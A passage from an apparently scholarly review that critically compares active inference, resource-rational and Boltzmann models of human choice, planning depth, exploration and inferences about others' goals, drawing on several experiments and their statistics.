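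Participants did favour variety. Schwartenbeck and colleagues predicted each choice from the differences between the lotteries in expected utility, risk (how much the utilities of the possible snacks varied) and entropy. Both entropy and utility affected people's choices, and the model that included entropy outperformed the one that left it out, with an exceedance probability of 0.99 (0.92 on the closely matched trials alone). The researchers also fitted a full active inference model and an expected-utility model. In the trials where active inference predicted a clear preference but expected utility predicted roughly even odds or the opposite preference, 75 per cent of choices agreed with active inference.

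That figure may overstate active inference's success, because the researchers picked the trials using models already fitted to these participants' choices. A more serious problem is that every snack in a lottery was equally likely, so entropy depended only on the number of snacks. People who simply prefer longer lists would have made the same choices. Lotteries with unequal chances would separate the two explanations. A lottery with three equally likely snacks has an entropy of 1.10 nats. If one snack has a 90 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each, the entropy is 0.39 nats, although the list is just as long. With γ = 1, active inference predicts that someone who likes all three snacks equally will choose the first lottery over the second two-thirds of the time.

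In a control experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the colours from their chosen set. They too tended to choose the larger set. Schwartenbeck and colleagues argue that this result lies outside economic theory because nobody gains anything from a coloured square. But a square appeared after every choice, so people who were tired of one colour had an ordinary reason to want another. The snack experiment is less open to this objection because only one choice counted.

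An earlier experiment offered money instead. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, mainly tested whether dopamine-rich brain regions track precision, but also compared models of participants' choices. In each game, a participant saw an offer of either 9 to 15 pence or 29 to 35 pence, and could accept it or wait. After each wait, the offer could stay the same, disappear or rise to 80 pence. As the game went on, the offer became more likely to disappear and less likely to rise. Participants practised for an hour beforehand so that learning the odds would have little effect on the results.

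To see what active inference adds here, suppose the current offer is 32 pence, and waiting gives a 40 per cent chance of 80 pence and otherwise nothing. Both choices are worth 32 pence on average, so someone who maximises expected money is indifferent. But waiting has an entropy of 0.67 nats, and accepting has none. With γ = 1, active inference therefore predicts that the person waits 66 per cent of the time.

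The researchers compared active inference with a version that kept expected utility and dropped the entropy term. The two models differ in nothing else, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. Across the 24 people in the analysis, active inference explained 81 per cent of the variation in choices (an R² of 0.81), slightly more than the 78 per cent explained by expected utility. Active inference explained more for 21 of the 24 people, and its exceedance probability was above 0.99.

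The 81 per cent figure is for the group as a whole. The model predicted some people much better than others, with R² for individuals ranging from 0.14 to 0.98 and averaging about 0.59.

The entropy term may also reflect a liking for risk. In the expected-utility model, utility rose in proportion to money, so the model could not represent someone who enjoys a gamble. Such a person would wait for the 80 pence, just as someone who values variety would. The snack experiment accounted for risk separately and still found an effect of entropy, but it could not distinguish that effect from the effect of the number of snacks. A single experiment with unequal chances and a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk would address both problems.

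### Paying for information

Information is harder to test than variety, because information is usually useful. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to collect apples in an imaginary forest over 120 rounds, knowing that more apples meant more money. One path always gave six apples. The second path gave 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12, with good odds in one context and poor odds in the other, and the context changed at random from round to round. In some rounds, participants could give a ranger one apple to find out the context before choosing a path.

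Participants usually asked, but this doesn't show that they were curious, because the answer was worth more than an apple. The risky path gave 9.6 apples on average in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one. If the two contexts are equally likely, that makes 6 apples on average, the same as the safe path. A person who asks can take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, which gives

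(9.6 + 6) / 2 − 1 = 6.8 apples

So anyone who knows the odds and plans one step ahead should ask, with or without a bonus for information.

Participants did not know the odds at first, so the comparison depends on how each model learns them. The researchers compared active inference with two reinforcement learning models, which learn from reward. The model-free learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, while the model-based learner learns how the environment behaves and uses this to plan. Active inference had the best BIC score, even though it had five adjustable parameters, compared with two for the model-free learner and three for the model-based one.

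Both competing models could in principle learn that the ranger's answer was worth an apple. According to the appendix to *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, each calculates the value of asking as the apples it leads to, minus the apple given up to ask, and adds no value for learning itself. The model-based learner starts with an estimate of six apples for the risky path in either context, so it initially calculates that asking would lose an apple and gain nothing. It can learn the value of asking only after making enough random choices to learn that the contexts differ.

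The instructions told people that the two contexts had different rewards, which gave them a good reason to ask from the first round. They also had 120 rounds in which to use whatever they learned, so a person who cared only about apples but planned for the whole game could have asked early too. The experiment is good evidence that people don't just find information by accident, but it provides little evidence about whether they value information for its own sake.

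The active inference model was also more flexible than the standard formula for G, which fixes the weight of information relative to preference. The model had separate adjustable weights for learning the odds, learning the context and gaining apples, so a good fit cannot confirm that fixed ratio. The most direct test of curiosity would be to set both information weights to zero, refit the model to people's choices, and see how much worse it does. Zhang, Tian and colleagues simulated an agent with both weights at zero and found that it took much longer to learn to ask, but the only alternatives they fitted to people's choices were the two reinforcement learning models.

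In the reviews that eLife published with the study, one reviewer of the first version, which had only a model-free competitor, doubted that beating it would be strong evidence for active inference. Zhang, Tian and colleagues responded by adding the model-based learner, a penalty for extra parameters, and a check that the scoring could identify which model had produced simulated data. They also conceded that a better reinforcement learning model, with a similar way of exploring, was possible. That concession still applies to the final version, because neither competitor explores in order to learn.

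The same reviewer asked twice for a direct comparison between the model's predictions and what people did. Zhang, Tian and colleagues first replied that small differences between the simulations and the experiment made this impossible, but then added a trial-by-trial comparison. The model followed most of the changes in people's choices. However, it did not reproduce how some participants, late in the game, still occasionally took the risky path in the bad context, where they could expect to lose by it. The researchers suggest that participants had begun to forget the odds and wanted to check them.

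A less prominent result comes closer to testing whether people value information they cannot use. When participants did not know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often. Both paths gave six apples on average, but the payout from the risky path also gave participants some information about the context of that round. They could not use it, because they had already chosen and the next round's context was random. For someone who knows the odds, this information amounts to 0.32 nats. With γ = 1 and the standard weights, active inference predicts that such a person takes the risky path 58 per cent of the time. The roughly equal split could mean that people gave the information no value, or that they valued it but a mild dislike of risk cancelled the effect.

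### Exploring while the odds change

The largest test outside psychiatry uses data from two-step task experiments that other researchers had designed for a different purpose. In this task, a person first chooses between two options. One leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and the other has the reverse probabilities. On each screen, the person chooses again between two options, whose chances of paying out drift over time.

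Psychologists use this task to separate model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a person picks the option that usually leads to pink, lands on blue instead, and wins. A model-free learner repeats the first choice because it led to a win, while a model-based learner switches to the other option because it is more likely to lead to blue. The standard model of the task is a hybrid of these two strategies.

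*Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) compared this hybrid with a group of active inference models on four public datasets. In the Shock dataset, the outcomes were electric shocks instead of money, either for the participant or someone else. The table gives the estimated percentage of people whom active inference described better, for each score the researchers used.

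| Dataset | People | Active inference better, by AIC | Active inference better, by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86 | 82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | 89 | 87 |
| Online | 197 | 43 | 68 |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 50 and 41 | 66 and 65 |

Active inference won clearly in the two smallest datasets. In the other two, the winner depended on whether the models were scored by AIC or BIC, and active inference did better on BIC. Gijsen and colleagues attribute this to extra parameters in the active inference models that did not improve the fit enough. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, because BIC penalises parameters more heavily than AIC. Since the winner changes with the size of the penalty, these two datasets do not favour either model much.

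The datasets differ in how much participants planned, as well as in size. Participants in the Magic Carpet and Spaceship datasets received an intuitive explanation of every feature of the task, and they planned more. In the Online and Shock datasets, people relied more on repeating choices that had just been rewarded. The hybrid model can reproduce that tendency, but the active inference models cannot because they are purely model-based.

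Planning also seems to account for much of active inference's success in the two small datasets. The more a person's choices showed signs of planning, the better active inference did relative to the hybrid, with correlations of 0.71 for Magic Carpet and 0.63 for Spaceship. Information-seeking was more weakly linked to active inference's advantage. Gijsen and colleagues measured information-seeking with λ, the sharpness of a person's preferences, where a lower λ gives information more influence. The correlations between λ and active inference's advantage were −0.35 for Magic Carpet and −0.45 for Spaceship, and only the Spaceship correlation was statistically significant.

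In every dataset, most people had a λ either below 1 or close to 10, the highest value the researchers allowed. In the model, winning is worth 2λ nats more than not winning. An outcome with two possible results provides at most 0.69 nats of information, so at λ = 10 information has almost no influence. By this measure, about half of the participants were sensitive to information and the rest behaved almost as though only reward counted. An observer who assumed everyone was equally curious would be wrong about many of them.

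The split is somewhat uncertain because λ is hard to estimate. Gijsen and colleagues simulated choices with known values of λ and then estimated λ from those choices. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.85 for Magic Carpet and 0.74 for Spaceship, with large errors for some people. Large values are especially hard to estimate because once preferences are so sharp that information hardly matters, sharpening them further has little effect on choices.

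The participants in the two small datasets also seemed to explore deliberately. After their first choice led to its usual screen, they tended to switch to the other option two or three rounds later, whether or not they had won. Some reported visiting one screen several times on purpose and then trying the other. The hybrid model did not show this switching pattern. Active inference showed it much more weakly than the human data did, even when the simulations used only the parameters of people with a low λ. If these people were exploring, the epistemic part of G captured only a little of how they did it.

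Two other differences between the models complicate the comparison. The hybrid model keeps a single estimate of each option's value, while the active inference models keep a probability distribution over each option's chance of paying out. Most of the active inference models also include forgetting, which means that confidence fades for options the person hasn't tried recently. The one version without forgetting did poorly on every dataset. Gijsen and colleagues note that adding forgetting has improved other models of this task, so a hybrid with forgetting would have been a stronger competitor. They acknowledge that the models differ in both learning and choosing, and describe their analysis as a proof of principle.

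The models also plan differently. The hybrid values a screen by the better of its two options, since a sensible person would pick that one. The active inference models add up the scores of both options, as if the person were equally likely to take either. A better fit could therefore come from how the models learn or plan rather than from valuing information.

### A larger set of competitors

One way to address the problem of weak competitors is to compare active inference with more models. *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (Hakimi, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 models, seven from reinforcement learning and eight from active inference. The data came from 443 people: 242 with depression, most of whom also had an anxiety disorder, 147 with substance use disorders, and 54 with no diagnosis. Each person played 20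 blocks of 16 trials in a game with three options. Each option's chance of paying out stayed the same within a block and changed between blocks.

The best model was an active inference model, with a protected exceedance probability of 1. It had five parameters: how random a person's choices are at the start, how fast they learn from wins, how fast they learn from losses, how quickly they forget, and how pessimistic they are about options they haven't tried. This model uses pessimism instead of a weight on information, because people who expect an untried option to lose have less reason to find out about it.

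The model's top prediction matched the person's choice on 67 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here. When the odds stay fixed for 16 trials, people who have found a good option tend to stick with it, so even predicting that they will repeat their last choice should beat random guessing. It would be more informative to measure how much active inference improves on that rule.

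This is still the strongest result for active inference in a large sample. Some of the competing reinforcement learning models were fairly sophisticated, with different learning rates for wins and losses, or learning rates that changed with the size of the surprise. But the comparison was between whole sets of assumptions. The winning model combined forgetting, two learning rates and a level of randomness that rose after bad surprises and fell after good ones. The result shows that this combination describes these people well, but it does not isolate the contribution of expected free energy.

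Hakimi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether active inference's parameters could distinguish between psychiatric conditions, rather than to test the theory itself. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they won, how fast they responded, or how often they stayed after a win or switched after a loss, but their fitted parameters did differ. People in both patient groups forgot faster than people without a diagnosis, and people with depression learned faster from losses than people with substance use disorders. These differences were small, with group membership accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in forgetting. If the differences hold up in new samples, they would show that the model captures something that simple counts of wins and switches do not, which would make it a useful measuring tool even if another theory could measure the same things.

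### Which model is being tested?

The active inference models differed across these experiments. In the snack lotteries, the value of variety was fixed relative to the value of the snacks, as the theory requires. In the forest game, information had its own weights. In the two-step task, λ set the balance, and in the psychiatric study, much of the curiosity came from people's initial pessimism. Each choice is reasonable for its task, but the five successful fits do not all support the same model.

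A stricter test would be to estimate a person's parameters in one game and use them to predict the same person's choices in another. Gijsen and colleagues cite work in which parameters fitted to people's behaviour correlated across time, so part of what these models measure may be stable. It is a separate question whether a person's curiosity about drifting payouts also predicts their choice between snack lotteries. The answer matters to an observer, who usually has to apply assumptions about people from one situation to another.

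Gijsen and colleagues list several other ways people might value information, which simpler experiments cannot distinguish from active inference. People might give a fixed bonus to whichever option they have explored least, or give each option a bonus that depends on how often they have tried it. They might alternate between periods of exploring and periods of collecting rewards, instead of weighing the two at every choice. Or they might explore more when they have more time left to use what they learn. In the version of active inference that Gijsen and colleagues fitted, the value of information does not depend on the time left, so varying the number of remaining rounds would distinguish it from that last possibility.

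In most of these games, people learn about an option only by choosing it, and they choose rewarding options more often, so they learn most about the options that pay best. This makes it hard to tell whether they avoid an option because it is familiar or because it is poor. Gijsen and colleagues describe a study by Horvath and others that separated reward from information by hiding the payout on some trials, so that choosing an option earned a reward but taught the person nothing. People were sensitive to information, as measured by the same divergence that appears in G. This is more direct evidence for the epistemic term than a better overall fit in a game where reward and information go together.

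None of the five model comparisons described here included a resource-rational model, although such a model might explain some of the same results, such as those from the two-step task. Strategy has little effect on how much people win in this task, and Gijsen and colleagues say this is probably why the participants who sought information earned no more than the others. A resource-rational person would notice that planning adds little to their winnings and do something easier, such as repeating whatever worked last time, which is roughly what people did in the Online and Shock data. The fuller instructions in the other two experiments may have made planning easy enough to be worthwhile. Active inference and the hybrid model both leave out the effort of planning, so anyone using them has to attribute this difference to the participants themselves.

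The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting the effects of limited thinking. In the forest game, everyone had two seconds to think before they could respond, and in the game with the 80-pence offer they had one and a half. With these times fixed, a person who chose erratically because they needed longer to think looks the same as a person who was unsure of their plans, and the models represented both as low precision.

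## How well do noisy and resource-limited models predict how people plan?

A person's final choice shows little about how they planned it, because many lines of thought can end in the same choice. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) counted more than 2.7 billion orders in which a player could think through the steps of a game with only eight possible routes. To compare models of planning, researchers therefore need some evidence of the thinking as well as the choice.

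### Planning with mouse clicks

An earlier study by Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018), used a game that makes part of this thinking visible. Players choose one of six routes through a network of 12 locations. Each location hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, all four values equally likely. Before setting off, a player can click on locations to see what they hold, but loses one point for each click. Each click stands in for thinking about one future step, so researchers can see where a player looks and when they stop.

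Because the researchers set the charge and the rewards, they could calculate the resource-rational strategy exactly. For example, suppose a smaller game has two routes with one hidden location each, and the player has clicked on one location. If it holds +10, the other route cannot be better, and if it holds −10, the other cannot be worse, so the player should stop in both cases. If it holds +5, there is a one-in-four chance that the other route holds +10, so a second click is worth 5/4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than the charge. A second click is worth the same after −5, because the other route might hold −10. If the charge were 1.50 points, a second click would never be worthwhile.

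In the full game, 51 people each played 30 rounds. The resource-rational strategy described their clicks best, with a BIC of 30,625. Best-first search, which looks further along whichever route seems most promising, came second with 31,744. Breadth-first search, which checks all the first steps before any second steps, scored 32,387. Depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying another, scored 32,454, and random clicking scored 34,579. The three search strategies could stop at a good enough route, or prune (ignore a route once it looked bad enough). The researchers calculated all these scores on the same data they used to fit the models.

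People still departed from the best strategy in about 45 per cent of their decisions about what to click and when to stop. Most of these departures were clicks on the wrong location. Of the rest, stopping too early was more than four times as common as stopping too late. People also liked to look at locations in the order they would visit them. They preferred to check a first step over a second step by 73 to 10 per cent, although the two are equally good under the best strategy.

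The 2022 study was stricter because it scored the models on held-out data. It also tested 48 versions of the search strategies, with different shortcuts for saving effort, and replaced the charge for each click with a three-second wait. In the first experiment, the resource-rational model predicted the held-out clicks better overall than any of the 48. It was the best model for 45 individuals, but a form of best-first search was best for 41 and some other model for nine. Best-first search earns almost as much as the best possible strategy in that game, so the two are hard to tell apart.

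The second experiment varied where the large rewards were. When they were all at the start of the routes, the best strategy was close to breadth-first search, and when they were all at the end, it was close to depth-first search. People changed their strategy to match. This is stronger evidence for the resource-rational model than a good fit in one game, because a fixed search order could not explain the change. However, when large rewards could be anywhere, a form of best-first search predicted people's behaviour better than the resource-rational model.

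People also kept planning in travel order. In a third experiment, where players could click anywhere and no part of a route had larger rewards than another, 92 per cent of their clicks followed on from a location they had already seen, compared with 76 per cent for the resource-rational model. In a fourth, people planned road trips by looking up hotel prices. Breadth-first search predicted their searches better than the resource-rational model until Callaway and colleagues added a preference for planning forwards to the model, which then predicted them best. They suggest that people find it easier to imagine what follows from an action than to work backwards from a result. That is plausible, but they added the preference to match people's behaviour and did not derive it from a measured limit on thinking.

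Planning is also easier in the game than it usually is. Everything a player has uncovered stays on the screen, nothing happens by chance during the journey, and players get immediate feedback over many rounds. These experiments therefore show that people can plan efficiently in small problems after practice, which is a weaker claim than the full theory.

### Pursuing a goal while things change

In real life, circumstances often change while people are pursuing a goal. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, asked people to manage a simulated farm, where they adjusted nutrients, herbicides and pesticides to reach a target state by a deadline. The farm followed the rule

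next state = A × state + B × action

where A describes how the farm changes by itself and B describes the effects of the player's actions.

An ideal player plans all the rounds together and spreads the effort over them, because the penalty for effort grows with the square of each adjustment. Suppose a player has three rounds to raise one quantity by 12, and nothing else affects it. Three adjustments of 4 have a total penalty of 3 × 4² = 48, while a single adjustment of 12 has a penalty of 144. A player who looks only one round ahead makes larger adjustments when further from the target. A player with limited attention keeps track of only the most useful causes and effects and leaves some controls unused.

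Models with these limits described people better than the ideal planner did, and Prystawski and colleagues conclude that both short planning horizons and limited attention shaped people's behaviour. The models also outperformed two weak baselines, one that adjusted randomly chosen quantities in the right direction and one that did nothing. People were much less efficient than the ideal planner, and this result is more informative because an observer who assumed ideal planning would misread the farmer who ignores a useful control.

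### How many moves ahead do people look?

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The researchers estimated how far ahead players looked by fitting a model of search to their moves. Players looked further ahead as they became more skilled, as Gobet and Waters (2023) explain in *Searching for answers*. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses the average depth from those data, which it puts at roughly five moves, to represent players with hours of practice.

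Planning depth improved, and the news site SciTechDaily reports that better planning also went with recognising patterns faster and more accurately. A beginner may therefore play badly both because they misjudge positions and because they stop searching too soon.

People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave people gem-collecting puzzles that needed plans of one to eight steps. In each group of puzzles, a planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve them best matched most of people's initial plans. Neither a fixed depth for each person nor a fixed amount of random noise would produce this pattern.

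### Planning with part of the scene

People can also save effort by leaving objects out of their planning. Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed a theory called value-guided construal, in which people plan with a simplified picture of the world that includes an object only if it improves the plan enough to be worth keeping in mind. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out that to work out exactly which objects to ignore, people would first have to plan with all of them, which is the effort they were trying to avoid.

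In their alternative, a person starts with an almost empty picture and imagines moving towards the goal. When the imagined path is about to run into a wall, they add it to the picture. They gradually forget walls they no longer need. The imagined path comes from the same noisy search that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in their model of short plans. Suppose two routes look equally good, but an obstacle blocks one of them near the end. Value-guided construal always includes the obstacle, while the just-in-time model includes it only if the person happens to imagine starting down the blocked route.

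Chen and colleagues compared the just-in-time model with value-guided construal on Ho and colleagues' existing data from people navigating mazes. When people saw the whole maze and then had to remember where the walls were, the models did almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for just-in-time and 0.93 for value-guided construal. In two other experiments, people had to move the mouse over a wall to reveal it. The just-in-time model did much better in these, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. But these two experiments forced people to discover the maze piece by piece, which is how the just-in-time model works. The memory experiment, where the models performed similarly, is closer to ordinary planning.

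### Limited search against random noise

None of these studies directly compared limited planning with the Boltzmann formula for choosing actions. Jacob and colleagues did so with what they call a latent inference budget, a hidden number n that sets how much computation a person does before acting:

P(action | state) = Σ P(n) × P(action | state, n)

The sum runs over the possible budgets, n. In a maze, n is the number of steps the person looks ahead. In a language game, it is the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other player will understand, and in chess it is the number of positions the search explores. The researchers estimated how common each budget was in different groups, then compared the results with those from a model in which they adjusted another parameter instead. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

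| Task | Whose behaviour | Adjustable budget | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents | 44 | 20 (Boltzmann) |
| Language game, grouped by players' skill | People | 84.0 | 83.9 (Boltzmann) |
| Language game, grouped by difficulty | People | 82.7 | 83.5 (Boltzmann) |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | People | 44.17 | 43.77 (how widely the search explores) |

The only large difference is in the mazes. Jacob and colleagues measured it on held-out states, but the behaviour came from five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model had the same form as the program that produced the data, so its success shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but is not evidence about whether people plan this way.

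In the language game, one player describes one of three colours and the other has to pick it out. Jacob and colleagues set aside a tenth of nearly 47,000 rounds for testing. A model that took every description literally identified 83.3 per cent of the colours, so adding a budget or noise could explain little more. The noisy model did slightly better than the budget model when the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty.

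In the chess study, the budget model correctly predicted about four more moves in every thousand than the alternative, which was not a Boltzmann model. Adding any search made a bigger difference. A model that imitated human moves without searching predicted 42.06 per cent of them, while a search with the same fixed budget for everyone predicted 43.64 per cent. The estimated budgets grew with the player's rating and with the time allowed, as they should if they measure how much people think. The budget is therefore easier to interpret than a noise setting, even though it barely improves the predictions.

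### Mistakes that repeat

Whatever budget or β the observer chooses, a model that draws each action separately cannot learn from a person's consistent mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, change what the person chooses. Instead of choosing each action or path afresh, the person has one policy for every situation, and better policies are exponentially more likely:

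P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The observer combines this with a prior over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts. When the prior's parameter α is low, the observer expects people to usually do the same thing whenever they are in the same situation.

For example, if a walker has two equally good routes and has taken the same one on all n trips so far, the probability that they take it again is

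(n + α) / (n + 2α)

With α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan used, the predicted probability that the walker takes the route is 50 per cent before the first trip, 86 per cent after one trip and 95 per cent after four. Under the ordinary Boltzmann formula, it stays at 50 per cent however many trips the observer has seen. If the route is worse than the other, the probability starts lower but still rises with each trip. The new model can therefore represent the walker with a bad map, which a model of independent slips could not.

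Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy version of the Boltzmann model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together in a kitchen. The goal is known, so the test was to predict each player's next action from what they had done so far. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy version predicted people almost as well as a neural network trained to imitate other people's play in a separate set of games, although it used no human data except the few minutes of play it was predicting.

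Two details of the test partly explain why the Boltzmann model did so badly. More than half of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the Boltzmann model did better, though it was still behind the other two. They also didn't fit β to people, but set it to 10 because lower values made the simulated players useless at the game. With β fitted to enough human data, the model should do at least about as well as random, since it chooses at random when β is 0. The result shows that the Boltzmann model predicts people poorly with a β suited to playing the game, but not that it does so with every β.

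A version of the model that learned only each player's habits, with no information about rewards, also seemed to do well at first, but it predicted poorly once the "stay" actions were removed. This supports starting from the goal, because the observer needed to know what the players were trying to do as well as their habits.

### Comparing the options, or judging only one

All these ways of choosing actions involve comparing the available options. Foraging animals may do something simpler and stay in one place until it is no longer good enough. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, found signs of this in people too.

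In the first of their five experiments, 258 people repeatedly drew cards from one of two decks, winning money for each ace. The share of aces in each deck drifted over time. Suppose the current deck wins 70 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent. With β = 5 and a win worth one unit, the Boltzmann formula predicts that a person who knows these odds switches 44 per cent of the time. If the decks win 40 and 10 per cent of the time, the prediction falls to 18 per cent, because the gap between them is larger. A person who instead compares the current deck with a threshold of 50 per cent, with the same amount of noise, would switch 27 per cent of the time in the first case and 62 per cent in the second.

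People's choices looked more like the second rule. They switched more when both decks were poor, and a model with a threshold had a better AIC (47,675) than a simple model that compares the decks (49,840). Only three people, about 1 per cent, showed statistically reliable effects of both decks' values in the direction that comparing them would produce. That figure probably understates how many people compare the decks, because the test detected an effect of even the current deck's value in fewer than half the participants.

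The experiment with three options gives clearer evidence. Someone who compares options should usually leave a poor one for the better of the other two. Only 2 to 8 per cent of people reliably did so, depending on the analysis, and chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent. Comparing the options would also have earned people more, so the task's rewards did not favour using a threshold.

A comparison model remains a serious competitor to the threshold model. With an added tendency to repeat past choices, it scored 47,351, better than the simple threshold model. Adding the same tendency to the threshold model produced the best score, but the typical person's AIC was then only 0.21 lower than under the comparison model (168.64 versus 168.85). Zid and colleagues did not test the models on held-out choices, except in a check on four people they had excluded for choosing the same deck all 300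 times. Simulations of the threshold model produced such people about 40 times as often as simulations of the comparison model.

Threshold use is hard to reconcile with either active inference or the Boltzmann model, because both make the probability of an action depend on the scores of all the others. It fits more easily with resource rationality, because a person who uses a threshold has to keep track of only one value. But the evidence for a threshold comes from repeated gambles, where people had to remember how each deck had been doing. In the 2022 route game, where the values stayed on the screen, people's decisions to stop planning depended on the value of the best route and its lead over the next best. They gave the lead about twice as much weight as the value, while the resource-rational model gave it almost five times as much. People may therefore compare options when the information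 is in front of them, and rely more on a threshold when they have to remember it.

### What random noise captures and what it misses

Even the successful models of limited planning need some randomness. In the 2018 route game, Callaway and colleagues made every strategy noisy and allowed up to a quarter of the clicks to be completely random. The best model still improved the log-likelihood by only 11.5 per cent over random clicking. Some of this unpredictability is unavoidable, because many locations are interchangeable and no theory could predict which one a person will click first. Noise is a reasonable way to describe these choices. It also describes averages over many people well, and in the language game a noisy model predicted people as well as a detailed account of their reasoning did.

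It is much worse at identifying where people go wrong. In the same route game, people earned about 70 per cent as much as the best strategy, but in 98.6 per cent of rounds they chose the best route given what they had uncovered. They lost points because of where they looked and when they stopped, and almost never because they chose the wrong route given what they knew. An observer who saw only the routes, and assumed that players knew what every location held, would have mistaken consistent choices based on partial information for random errors.

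Adding noise to a model is also a poor way to represent people thinking less. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen, earning more for larger disks. People saved effort by looking less far ahead or updating their plans less often, rather than by calculating less precisely. Lowering β makes every choice less precise, so it would misrepresent how these people saved effort.

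It is still unclear how much of the remaining noise is really random. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains neural networks on a very large set of human moves in four-in-a-row to estimate how accurately the best possible model could predict them. If a network predicts moves that a planning model treats as noise, those moves have a pattern that the planning model does not capture.

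## Which model best matches the way people judge each other's goals?

When models are tested against onlookers' judgements instead of actors' choices, inverse planning usually fits people's answers closely. The Boltzmann formula is good enough when the actor makes only small mistakes, but a model with limited planning does better when a bad plan ruins the actor's chances of reaching the goal. Researchers have rarely tested active inference this way, because they have mostly used it to build simulated observers, not to explain human ones.

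### Moving dots and food trucks

In the maze experiment described earlier, Baker and colleagues always used the Boltzmann formula to model the dot's movements, with a small penalty for each step until the dot reached its goal. They varied the kinds of goal that the observer considers. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and then said where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. The table gives each version's correlation with people's answers.

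| What the observer assumes | Judging during the journey | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The fixed-goal versions did badly in the second experiment because they infer the same goal for every point on a path, whereas people thought the dot had changed its goal.

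The range of goals that a model allowed also affected how noisy the dot's movements seemed. In the first experiment, the best value of β was 0.5 for the version with one fixed goal and 2 for the version with a changing goal. If one step is worth one unit less than another, the dot is 61 per cent as likely to take the worse step when β = 0.5, but only 14 per cent as likely when β = 2. The fixed-goal version has more noise because an observer who assumes that the goal never changes has to treat any change of goal as random error.

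In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people judge the goals of actors who can't see everything. In one scene, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A second parking space, hidden behind a building, may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears in the scene.

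The model jointly infers what the student believes and wants. It assumes that he notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses each step by the Boltzmann formula, weighing the food against the walk. Across 73 scenes, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements of desires and 0.78 with their judgements of beliefs. The correlations were 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs in a version where the student already knows where every truck is, and 0.75 and 0.10 in one where walking takes no effort. A heuristic based only on his movements did almost as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62).

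The 0.91 needs two qualifications. The scenes fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and coming back, and the model predicted how judgements of desire differed between types but not between scenes of the same type. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenes because the behaviour in them didn't fit a rational actor, and an observer's ideas about human error would matter most in those scenes.

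In another experiment, observers saw the actor's path but not the food carts, and guessed where each cart was. The model's correlation with their guesses was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a movement heuristic. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies the same approach to statements about what an actor believes, and the full model again matched people's ratings better than simpler models did.

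People's judgements about the student's walk round the building also suggest how much curiosity they expect. Someone who likes Korean food best has no reason to look round the corner under the Boltzmann formula, but he does under active inference. If he thinks the three possibilities for the far space are equally likely, looking is worth ln 3, or 1.10 nats. An observer who assumed this would consider it plausible that he preferred Korean food all along and was just curious. People judged that he liked Mexican food best, which suggests that they don't expect much idle curiosity. This evidence is weak, though, because an observer who assumed active inference would agree with them if the walk was tiring enough to outweigh 1.10 nats.

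### The wasted key

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies how observers interpret serious mistakes. Its model adds two more kinds of error to the limited-budget planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The actor may temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one, or may accidentally carry out the wrong action.

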